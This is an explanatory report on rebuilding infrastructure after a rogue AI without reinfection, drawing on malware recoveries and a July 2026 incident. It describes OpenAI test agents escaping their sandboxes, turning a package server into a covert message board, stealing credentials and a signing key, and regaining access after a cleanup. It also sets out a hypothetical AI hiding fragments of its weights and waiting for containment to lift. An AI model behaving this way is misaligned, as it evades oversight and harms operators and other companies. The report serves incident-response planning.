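# Restoring infrastructure after a rogue AI response without reinfection

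## What has to be restored after a rogue AI, and what can bring it back

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and that people are trying to stop. Once it has been stopped, engineers must clean or rebuild the computers it ran on, repair the accounts and files it altered, and turn back on whatever the emergency response turned off, all without letting the AI return. No one has yet had to do this for a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The closest precedents are the recoveries from large outbreaks of ordinary malicious software, such as the NotPetya attack of 2017, and the clean-ups at OpenAI and Hugging Face after AI agents broke into their systems in July 2026. Most practical advice therefore comes from ordinary computer security, and some of it is poorly suited to dealing with an AI.

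### Terms and stages

A trained AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Developers save versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints. A copy of a rogue AI means a full set of its weights, running or stored. Cutting the power stops a running copy but leaves its files on the disk, and the same model will start again when a person or program loads them.

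A remnant is anything left behind that could help the AI return. Remnants include copies of the AI, programs it installed, accounts it opened, files it changed and related models that behave as it did. They also include credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Reinfection happens when the AI regains access to a system that people had already cleaned or rebuilt.

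The work falls into containment, eradication and recovery. Containment stops the AI from acting or spreading, for example by cutting networks or power, and doesn't necessarily remove anything. Eradication removes every copy and remnant of the AI. Recovery rebuilds systems and returns them to service. Suppose a copy is running on a hospital's booking server. Disconnecting the server from the network contains it. Eradicating it from the hospital means deleting the weights, the program that launches them and the account that program ran under, though copies may remain elsewhere. Recovery takes longer, because it involves erasing the server's disk, installing an operating system from a trusted stored image, loading the bookings from a backup and reconnecting the server to the network.

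These stages come from ordinary computer security. In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide that drew incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Writers on AI still cite that version, but the current revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that the circle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and recovery took a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The revision arranges the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Containment and eradication fall under "respond", while recovery is a separate function that may begin before the response ends.

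According to Nelson and colleagues, eradication includes deleting malicious programs, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that the intruder exploited. Recovery includes restoring from clean backups, rebuilding systems, installing patches and changing passwords. They add that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods are never fully discovered.

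All of this applies to a rogue AI, with one large reservation. NIST wrote the guidance for single organisations, which finish eradication when their own machines are clean. That is enough for ordinary security, even though the attackers still have computers of their own. Eradicating a rogue AI is far more ambitious because it means finding every copy on every machine, including machines whose owners don't know they hold one.

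### What the emergency response leaves behind

How much has to be rebuilt depends partly on the AI and partly on what people did to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, chose measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, and left out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. He doubts that any of the three would work reliably. Each would also cause a different kind of damage for the recovery team to repair.

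Nuclear warheads exploded high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy unprotected electronics where it is strongest. Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres may shield the computers inside. The power grid is more exposed, so a recovery team could be left without electricity or telephones while the AI's weights remained undamaged on disks in a data centre. Vermeer warns that if the AI could restore itself from backed-up systems, people would have crippled the computing, communications and power they needed to fight it. The damage would also be patchy, so nobody could assume that a given machine was disabled without inspecting it. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces strong fields over roughly 100,000 square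 kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.

An internet shutdown would leave nearly every machine intact, including those that hold the AI. Vermeer considers halting the routing of traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables. He concludes that each would at best contain the AI, which would have to be eradicated by some other means. People would also have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. A team that normally downloads its operating systems and security updates would need to have saved copies beforehand.

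That team also could not count on complete isolation. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to help. Industrial control systems, finance and public safety depend on the internet, so pressure to reconnect would begin on the first day.

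The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves between machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread similarly, then find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer calls both speculative but expects them to do less harm to infrastructure than a pulse or a shutdown.

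Even a successful response leaves the recovery team with a second self-spreading program on the machines. Vermeer would prefer the vermin to have an off switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and exploit it and partly because recovery "might be a secondary concern" in such a crisis. He does require human control of the hunter/killer, but doubts that a system restrained in this way could beat an unrestrained one. If whichever tool was used had no working off switch, the team would have to eradicate it as well, machine by machine.

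*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts advised the president while uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's infrastructure. In every run, the participants thought the agents had probably compromised critical systems so heavily that recovery might not be easy, and they wanted backups to which they could reset services such as finance, food and health care.

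### Lifting containment too early

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains why the order of the stages matters. It covers catastrophic cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Some are accidental, as when many AI systems interact faster than people can oversee them. Others are adversarial, meaning the AI works against the people trying to stop it.

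Containment in his framework denies an AI the infrastructure it depends on: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He grades the measures into three classes by severity. The mildest disrupt no more than a single data centre, the middle class restricts networks and computing more widely, and the most severe shuts down power and production. After measures in the two more severe classes, recovery has to repair the damage from containment as well as the damage from the AI. Containment can leave the AI in existence, as long as it cannot operate freely.

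Gruetzemacher's central argument is that the AI needs the same data centres, networks and power as everybody else, so if engineers restore them while a copy remains on some disk, they restore them to the AI as well. He writes that lifting containment without eradication (his term is threat neutralization) "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". After an accidental incident, engineers may need to do little more than disable the mechanism through which the systems coordinated, then restart in a diagnostic "safe mode". In an adversarial incident, he expects the AI to start up again by default as machines come back. If it is still running inside its confinement, it may also try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

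A second outbreak would probably not start from exactly the same position as the first. By then the responders would know what they were facing and might have repaired some of the flaws that let the AI spread. The AI might also know how its first attempt failed, as it does in Gruetzemacher's main example. Before anyone contains it, the AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a program that holds credentials for those devices and monitors the news and other communications. When these show that authorities are relaxing containment, the program issues a prompt that the AI wrote in advance, and the pieces begin to run together as one model.

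This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher concedes its weak points. A model spread over so many devices might need excessive computation and run very slowly, and collecting the credentials would take long planning and great skill in intrusion or persuasion. How seriously to take the scenario depends partly on evidence about whether AI systems can copy themselves unaided. It is still useful for planning a recovery. Because the program waits for signs of reconnection, weeks of quiet under containment would be almost no evidence of whether such a program exists. The arrangement also needs all its parts, so responders could break it by deleting the program, cancelling the credentials, or wiping enough devices to leave the weights incomplete.

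Waiting for certainty also does harm, because containment does more damage the longer eradication takes. Gruetzemacher thinks that digital outages lasting only days could cause severe shocks to supply chains, so he claims that containment alone is enough to begin recovery. This is consistent with his warning against lifting containment early if engineers restore only what they can with the containment still in place. In his illustration, power comes back while networks, including consumer devices, stay disconnected. If responders had cut the power but not the networks, they might disable the networks before restoring power.

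Water pumps and refrigerators would work again under such an arrangement, and any copy that became active would be on an isolated machine. A modern economy would still be far from recovered. Gruetzemacher adds that anything short of complete eradication reduces the chances of a full recovery. He expects people to be strongly tempted to reconnect, because the AI would probably show no sign of its presence.

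He also claims that replacing the infrastructure, meaning network and computing equipment, would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. Nelson and colleagues similarly recommend that a single organisation replace compromised hardware.

Confidence in the new equipment depends on what people put on it. A new server is no longer clean if engineers restore it from a backup that contains a copy of the AI, or if it accepts a password that the AI holds. A checkpoint in the developer's own archive would also survive replacing the equipment, unless someone had counted the archive as part of the infrastructure.

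### Four routes back

A recovery that is to last has to close four routes by which the AI could return. The examples are hypothetical.

1. A stored or running copy. A developer shuts the rogue model down but keeps a checkpoint, and an engineer later loads it for a test.
2. A program or altered file that can fetch or restart a copy. A scheduled task survives the clean-up and downloads the weights again a month after the network reopens.
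3. A valid credential or an unrepaired flaw. A freshly rebuilt server accepts an administrator's key that the AI copied before the shutdown.
4. Another model that has learned the same behaviour. A company deletes the rogue model and goes on using a smaller one that it trained on the rogue model's output.

Ordinary security practice works well for hidden programs, altered files, stolen credentials and unrepaired flaws, which make up most of what NIST lists under eradication and recovery. It helps less with stored copies of the rogue AI, because weights are only data and may sit in an archive or on a stranger's laptop without causing any suspicious activity. It helps least with related models, because their weights differ from the rogue AI's and a search for its files would miss them.

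The routes also depend on one another. A waiting program is harmless if no copy is left for it to start, and a stolen key is useless to an AI that no longer runs anywhere. Responders could worry less about the other routes if they were sure they had destroyed every copy and every related model, but they cannot be sure of this on machines that they do not own and may never see. A hospital or a power company therefore has to assume that a copy still exists somewhere else, and protect itself mainly by closing the routes through its own systems.

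## Estimating the time, people and equipment a rebuild needs

Closing those routes on a large network usually means erasing and rebuilding most of its machines. Recovery leaders need an early estimate of how long that will take, because a hospital will plan differently for ten days without its records than for four months. There has been no such recovery from a rogue AI to measure, so the estimates have to come from recoveries from ordinary malware and from one faulty software update.

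### How Maersk rebuilt after NotPetya

NotPetya was designed to destroy data, though it looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key. In June 2017 it struck companies that did business in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019) that it damaged 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications. He recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that only eight of the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen office still worked.

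Microsoft broke the encryption, but engineers would have had to unlock each machine separately. Instead, Banks chose to rebuild everything from a clean installation and believes this saved eight to ten days. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff and partners had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Shepherd reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that Snabe would normally have expected the job to take six months.

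Snabe called the machines "new", but he also spoke of reinstalling, and SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack* took him to mean fresh software on the company's devices. He also counted about twice as many applications as Banks, and neither man explains the difference. Their PC counts, which matter most for estimating labour, are much closer.

Ten days was also not the end of the recovery. Banks says that the business took three months to come fully back online.

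At Maersk, Banks had about 2,000 technical staff of his own and received 10,000 more people from Deloitte and IBM. He also borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not infected. People worked 20-hour days, and Maersk trained its sales and support teams to set up PCs so that the specialists could do harder work.

Maersk planned to send the clean installation to its offices on USB sticks but unexpectedly couldn't find a shop with enough of them. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied them onto sticks.

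The hardest thing to replace was the user directory, a database of who may log in to which computers and what they may do there. Maersk used Microsoft's Active Directory and kept copies on servers called domain controllers. NotPetya ruined about 150 of these, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, and Maersk had no offline backup of the directory. Much of its business data survived on storage systems and mainframes that NotPetya did not infect. But the index to the backups was on an infected server, and without the directory there was no network to restore the data to.

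One domain controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, a version the news site BTW Media traces to an investigation by *Wired* magazine. Banks places it in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Andy Powell, Maersk's head of information security, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019).

Lagos is the better-supported location because Banks directed the recovery himself. However, he was speaking eight years afterwards, and Powell did not join Maersk until 2018. The accounts also differ on the journey. Banks remembers a hard drive on the corporate jet, while The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that the server flew first class with an employee beside it.

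Banks thinks the copy of the directory saved Maersk as much as four weeks. Restoring the directory still took nine days. Powell thinks a company should aim for 24 hours, since it can repair little else until the directory is back. He described Maersk's position at one point in those nine days as "an extinction-level event", according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

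Estimates of the cost have grown. In early 2018, Snabe put it at $250 million to $300 million. In 2019, Banks put the lost revenue alone at $350million, and in 2025 put the cost of the attack and the recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. If both of Banks's figures are right and don't overlap, the total was over $1 billion.

It might have been higher if Maersk's staff had not kept the ships moving by working manually. They handled about 80% of the normal volume, and port authorities let containers through without customs clearance for four weeks, on the understanding that Maersk would file the papers later.

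### Comparing four other recoveries

A team that counts only the damaged machines will underestimate the work. Ransomware disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The company switched off many more to stop the spread. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precusor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number at over 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers.

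Hydro said it reviewed, cleaned and restored every PC and server in the company, but BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* notes that no public audit has confirmed this. If the claim is accurate, the company had to check about eight times as many machines as the malware had disabled. A rogue AI could make that ratio much larger, because a machine that holds a copy of the AI may keep working normally.

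Checking the computers was slow. Hydro's engineers set up a small network of computers they were sure were clean, then added others as they verified them. Employees in France ran an assembly line for rebuilt PCs, and drivers met at a petrol station to swap infected machines for clean ones. BloombergQuint reports that after three weeks Hydro had four working PCs in the United States.

Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* reported normal or near-normal output at most operations 24 days after the attack, although billing and reporting were still behind. Much of the work was manual. Some retired employees who remembered the old paper system had come back to help, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. An organisation can therefore restore its core service long before its computers, if someone still knows how to do the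 work without them.

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, had fewer specialists for its size and depended more on luck when ransomware struck it on 14 May 2021. It had about 350 IT staff for over 70,000 PCs and other devices and more than 4,500 servers, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned. It also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so the teams initially could not concentrate on the most urgent work.

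Six days after the attack, the criminals posted the decryption key online. PwC thinks that without it, recovery would have taken considerably longer and some data would probably have been lost permanently, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. Even with the key, the teams had restored only about half the applications after a month. By 21 September, they had restored all but 12 of the 1,087. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) gives the time to restore service as 130 days.

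Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, faced a shortage of hard drives after malware called Shamoon wiped its office computers in August 2012. Chris Kubecka, a security specialist who advised Aramco after the attack, said in CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) that the company flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia and bought 50,000 drives, paying extra to go ahead of other customers. Floods in Thailand had already reduced the world's supply, and she says other buyers paid slightly more until January 2013. Aramco could have reused the wiped drives, she explained in Dark Reading's *Inside The Aftermath Of The Saudi Aramco Breach*, but judged that sorting out the usable ones would take too long.

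Kubecka says Aramco needed five months to bring its systems back. Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012) reports that the company announced on 27 August, 12 days after the attack, that it had restored its main internal network. Both may be true, because a company can reconnect its main network while thousands of desks still have no working computer. An estimate therefore needs to specify whether it is for restoring the main network or for bringing all the systems back.

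The largest repair followed a faulty software update, not an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by a Microsoft estimate cited in CBS News's *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, going by the times in CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. Someone had to restart each one in a limited mode and delete the bad file, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike disaster exposes a hard truth about IT*. Within days CrowdStrike also offered customers a faster method, as The Record reported in *CrowdStrike says 'significant number' of the 8.5 million downed Windows devices are back online*.

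By 24 July more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' machines, were online again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compares the number online with the number before the update. The earlier number includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of broken machines back in service was probably lower. The recovery was still fast, because everyone knew which file to delete. Staff at thousands of organisations could work at once, and none of them had to wonder whether a repaired machine was safe.

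| Case | Machines | Time to core service | Time to full service | Outside helpers | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | 9 days for the user directory, 10 for reinstallation | 3 months | 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM, plus Microsoft | By luck, a power cut saved one copy of the directory |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | 3,200 disabled, over 26,000 shut down | 24 days to near-normal output at most operations | Idaho National Laboratory: over a year | Microsoft and other security companies | Usable backups and, by luck, a Danish plant's copy of software that a Norwegian plant had lost |
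| Irish health service, 2021 | Over 70,000 devices and 4,500 servers, not all of them encrypted | Days for the user directory, a month for half the applications | 130 days | Army, National Cyber Security Centre, private companies | By luck, the criminals released the key |
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | Al Defaiya: about 30,000 | Company's account: 12 days for the main network | Kubecka's account: 5 months | Hard-drive factories | Oil production ran on separate networks, by design |
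| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million | 5 days to over 97% of sensors online | 10 days to about 99% | Microsoft and CrowdStrike supplied tools | No intruder, and a known fault |

### Calculating the labour

If P people must rebuild N machines, each needing w person-days of work, and can share the work evenly, the rebuild takes N × w ÷ P days. Some jobs cannot be divided this way. If the longest of them takes D days, the whole rebuild takes at least D days, however many people are available.

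Maersk's rebuild provides rough values for all of these. If all 12,000 people worked all ten days, rebuilding 49,000 machines (45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers) took 120,000 person-days, or about 2.45 per machine. Restoring the directory took nine days. With 24,000 people, Maersk might have reinstalled its machines in five days, but nobody could have logged in to them normally until the ninth. Doubling the workforce would therefore have saved one day, whereas an offline copy of the directory might have saved a week.

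If a rogue AI spread so widely that people had to rebuild 100 million machines, about twelve times as many as the CrowdStrike update crashed, the work would take about 245 million person-days at Maersk's rate. A million people working every day would need about 245 days.

That total depends on several weak assumptions. Banks did not claim that all 12,000 people worked for all ten days. If many arrived late or left early, the true rate for that group was below 2.45 days per machine, so the figure is a maximum only for those people over those ten days. It leaves out the sales and support staff who set up PCs, and all the work in the following three months. It also counts a 20-hour day as one day. If everyone worked such hours, each machine took about six eight-hour days, and the total for 100 million machines rises to roughly 610 million eight-hour days.

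The Irish figures give a much lower rate. If the HSE's 350 IT staff had done nothing else for 130 days, they would have worked 45,500 person-days on about 74,500 machines, or about 0.6 per machine. At that rate, 100 million machines would take about 61 million person-days. But this leaves out the army, contractors and some hospitals' own IT teams, and the decryption key spared the staff a lot of rebuilding. Together, the two cases suggest somewhere between 60 million and 600 million person-days, which is too wide a range for planning a workforce.

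Multiplying one company's rate by a larger number of machines gives a doubtful estimate. Maersk prepared one clean installation and used it tens of thousands of times. The world's machines belong to many owners who run different software, and each owner has to do some work once, however few machines it has, such as restoring a directory or finding the backups. A dental practice with six computers has no IT department to do this. However, engineers can rebuild many cloud servers with a single script, at far less than a day's work each, if they trust the system that runs it.

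An organisation can quickly improve on these numbers by timing the rebuild of its first hundred machines and using that rate in place of Maersk's. It also needs a current inventory to get a reliable value for N. PwC recommends keeping one, along with a list of systems in order of priority. The order in which to restart services is a separate problem, but a team cannot estimate D until it knows which service all the others depend on.

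### Why a rogue AI would be harder

Maersk had several advantages in recovering from NotPetya, most obviously that the damage was visible. A technician could walk through the Copenhagen office and find the eight computers that still worked. A rogue AI that needs computers to run on has little reason to break them, so the recovery team would have to treat every machine it could have reached as suspect. However, if engineers can isolate them, machines that still work can stay in use for a while before being rebuilt, unlike Maersk's dead laptops, which were useless until someone reinstalled their software.

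NotPetya also did not adapt when Maersk began to rebuild. Banks says it infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and then "basically ran out of things to infect". Employees organised much of the recovery in WhatsApp groups on their own phones, and they had no reason to fear that NotPetya was reading their messages or sending false ones.

Hydro, which was dealing with human intruders, was more cautious. Its team rebuilt the network from a locked conference room and kept even the cleaners out. In Gruetzemacher's scenario, the rogue AI follows the recovery and responds to it. An AI that could do this would make such time-consuming precautions necessary everywhere.

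Reinfection would also add to the labour. If a fraction r of the machines rebuilt in each round is reinfected and has to be rebuilt again, the total work is 1 ÷ (1 − r) times the original amount. The 245 million person-days estimated from the Maersk rate would rise by a quarter, to about 306 million, if one in five machines were reinfected each round, and would double to 490 million if one in two were. The formula assumes that r stays constant, but a team that saw half its machines fail would presumably stop and look for the cause.

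Maersk's last advantage was that most of the world outside the company still worked. Powell estimates that NotPetya damaged about 600 companies, while Banks speaks of 7,000 targets. Either way, shops were still selling laptops, aircraft were flying and the big technology companies could send people. But when Banks phoned Microsoft for help, its chief executive told him he was not the first to call for help that day.

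In a global incident, thousands of organisations would want the same consultants in the same week. They could not all pay to jump the queue for hard drives, as Aramco did. Replacing one drive in each of 100 million machines would take 2,000 times as many drives as Aramco bought, so most teams would have to reuse the drives they had.

An internet shutdown of the kind Vermeer considers would also have stopped Maersk's partners from sending the clean installation over their networks. The CrowdStrike repair depended on the internet too, at least for distributing instructions and tools. The CrowdStrike outage is the only one of these cases that was close to global in scale, and the supplier, the networks and the power supply all kept working during it.

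### What to store beforehand

Organisations could replace some of this help with supplies set aside in advance. The most valuable would probably be offline copies of the user directory and the index to the backups. Maersk had an offline copy of its directory only by chance, because of a power cut. PwC advises keeping offline backups of all critical systems, including the directory, and testing that they can be restored. Powell calls offline backup "the best thing to invest in".

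A company could also keep known-good images on USB sticks or disks at each office, so that the rebuild could start without a working network or a trip to a shop. The sticks take up little room and cost almost nothing compared with Maersk's losses. Spare laptops and drives cost more, but a company would need only enough for the people who run the recovery and the most essential services. Hydro's plant in Pennsylvania was lucky to have old computers in storage, which its manager used to print orders for the factory floor.

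Paper is useful too. When Maersk's network went down, Banks sent his assistant to write telephone numbers on a sheet of A4. A printed sheet could also list the priority systems and give instructions for rebuilding a PC that a salesperson could follow. Training staff to follow those instructions would increase P more reliably than hoping to hire consultants, because staff would already be on site and no other company could hire them first.

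Agreements with outside specialists are harder to rely on. PwC recommends contracts that oblige a supplier to respond within a set time. These suit an attack on one organisation, but if every customer asked for help on the same day, the supplier would have to choose among them. A government that wanted hospitals and power stations helped first would need to agree this with suppliers beforehand.

All of these stores need replacing regularly. The telephone numbers go out of date, and a two-year-old installation image would bring back every flaw its makers had since fixed. Updating the images means connecting them, at least briefly, to a source of new software. If a rogue AI had already altered that source, it could reach the stockpile before anyone needed it.

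## Stopping the AI and removing what it left

Stored laptops and clean images help little while the AI is still running on the network, because it could reach each rebuilt machine when engineers connect it. Responders have to stop the AI and remove what it left before starting a large rebuild. The best-documented attempts took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and at OpenAI, where the first clean-up failed within two days.

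### The order of work

Ordinary incident response suggests five steps, which overlap in practice.

1. Stop running copies. Responders end the programs that run the AI, or cut their network connections if ending them would be unsafe.
2. Preserve evidence. They copy disks, logs and, where they can, the contents of memory before erasing anything.
3. Find the extent. They trace which machines, accounts and outside services the AI used, and when it first appeared on each.
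4. Cut access everywhere. They disable its accounts, cancel its credentials, block its connections and repair the flaws it used, all within as short a time as possible.
5. Rebuild. They erase the affected machines and install known-good images.

Stopping the AI can destroy evidence, because a computer loses the contents of its memory when it loses power. On a cloud server, engineers can often pause the machine and copy its memory first. On an office laptop, they may have to choose between cutting the power immediately and letting the AI run while they copy the memory.

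Investigators have to look back in time as well as across the network to find the extent of the AI's activity. OpenAI opened its first security incident on 5 July, but its investigators later found that agents (AI models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer) had been writing files to the affected server since 20 April. A search of only the previous week would have missed most of that history.

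The search also has to go outside the organisation. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes agents that stored files in a customer's account at an outside storage company, took over another customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and put stolen data in public datasets on Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have found all of this in its own logs.

### Acting at once or removing everything together

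Official guidance differs on how to remove intruders. In 2020 the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*. Its list of common mistakes includes resetting passwords or blocking the intruder's servers too early. An intruder with several sets of credentials switches to another, and the responders lose sight of what it is doing. Early action may also warn the intruder, who can then hide or do more damage. On this view, responders should watch until they know the full extent of the intrusion, then remove everything together.

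NIST's 2012 guide calls delayed containment dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets an intrusion continue may also be liable if the intruder uses its machines to attack others.

Both documents were written with human intruders in mind, and the agents at Hugging Face moved faster than most human teams. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one program to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If defenders spent a week mapping such an intrusion, their map would be out of date every day.

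Whether to stop the AI immediately or prepare first probably depends on where it is running. If it is on the organisation's own computers, stopping it immediately has little downside, because the stored records remain and a stopped program can't react to being discovered. Hugging Face was in a harder position because the agents were running at another company. It could block their access but couldn't stop them, and if it had closed one route, they could have tried another. Responders in that position may benefit from spending a few hours preparing to cut every known route at the same time. If the AI began reaching new systems in those hours, they would have to stop preparing and act immediately.

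OpenAI has since adopted a rule that favours speed. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This suits a laboratory, where an unnecessary pause delays some research, but a power company could not run its control room by the same rule.

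A quiet period in one organisation's logs is a poor reason to wait, because the AI may just be working somewhere else. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the attack consisted of two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. But OpenAI's own timeline shows the agents active every day from 8 to 13 July, sometimes on other companies' systems.

### The clean-up of 5 July

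The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended them to have no access to the internet or to one another. The agents could download software from an internal package server, JFrog's Artifactory. Agents in earlier training runs had turned this server into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

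OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet. It had another on 27 June, when an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and to the board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, and they kept using it until their traffic overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI's report doesn't describe a plan to use those days to map the agents' access and remove it all at once, so the company apparently took the risks of waiting without getting that benefit.

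On 5 July responders investigated the failed server. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for software packages), new scripts that let agents run commands, and altered settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, although the timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July.

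Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server went online, agents used it to reach the internet again. That afternoon they started a new message board, using folder names as the messages.

The responders had rightly kept the evidence, replaced the server instead of patching it, closed the flaw they knew about and reported it to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on the first day after the rebuild. But the agents then exploited a flaw that neither company had known about. Repairing the flaws already used is enough only against an intruder that can't find new ones.

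The clean-up also didn't change the agents themselves or their reasons for breaking in. OpenAI then launched new agents, some of them from a model whose training had overlapped with the first message board. It gave them a test that included many tasks they had no legitimate way to complete. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

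Poor communication between people contributed to the failure. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the incident of 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, though colleagues had seen it in use in May. The rebuild erased the first board only as a "side effect". If the responders had known what the board was for, they might have looked for other places on the new server where agents could leave notes.

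Notes that agents leave for each other are remnants, just as programs and accounts are. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reviewed the agents' messages and records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. The first agent was running short of computing budget at the time, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Its work would have continued even if it had been stopped, because the newer agent could read what it had written.

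### A key left for a different model

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the rebuilt package server used to sign login tokens. Anyone with such a key can create new administrator credentials. The agents left the encrypted key in a part of the server that others could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for using it.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents of another unreleased OpenAI model found these files and used them to become administrators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the reuse of the key. The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different later training. It needed neither a surviving copy of the first model nor instructions from it. Another AI or a human criminal can still find and use a stolen key when the AI that stole it no longer runs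 anywhere.

To close this route, the responders had to replace the signing key so that the server would reject everything made with the old one. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the server, because they could make a new credential at any time. A search for malicious programs would therefore not have kept them out, and deleting the administrator account they had made would have delayed them only until they made another.

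This was a failure of detection more than of removal, because OpenAI had not noticed the theft on 13 July and so nobody had tried to clean up after it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the outside storage account. Hugging Face then reported that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. If it already had that name on 17 July, exchanging technical details that day might have prevented the intrusion of 19 July.

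Responders were also slower than the agents on 19 July. A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of the machine hosting the package server and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. Responders who keep using a monitoring tool after such a theft need to check the tool too.

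### The removals from 20 July

The clean-up that followed was much larger than the one two weeks earlier. Some items in the table are parts of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together. A pod is a small unit of running programs on the cluster.

| What the agents used or might have altered | What OpenAI did | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym runs | Began stopping active runs, then blocked new ones | 19–20 July |
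| 6 pods that the models had created | Shut them down | 20 July |
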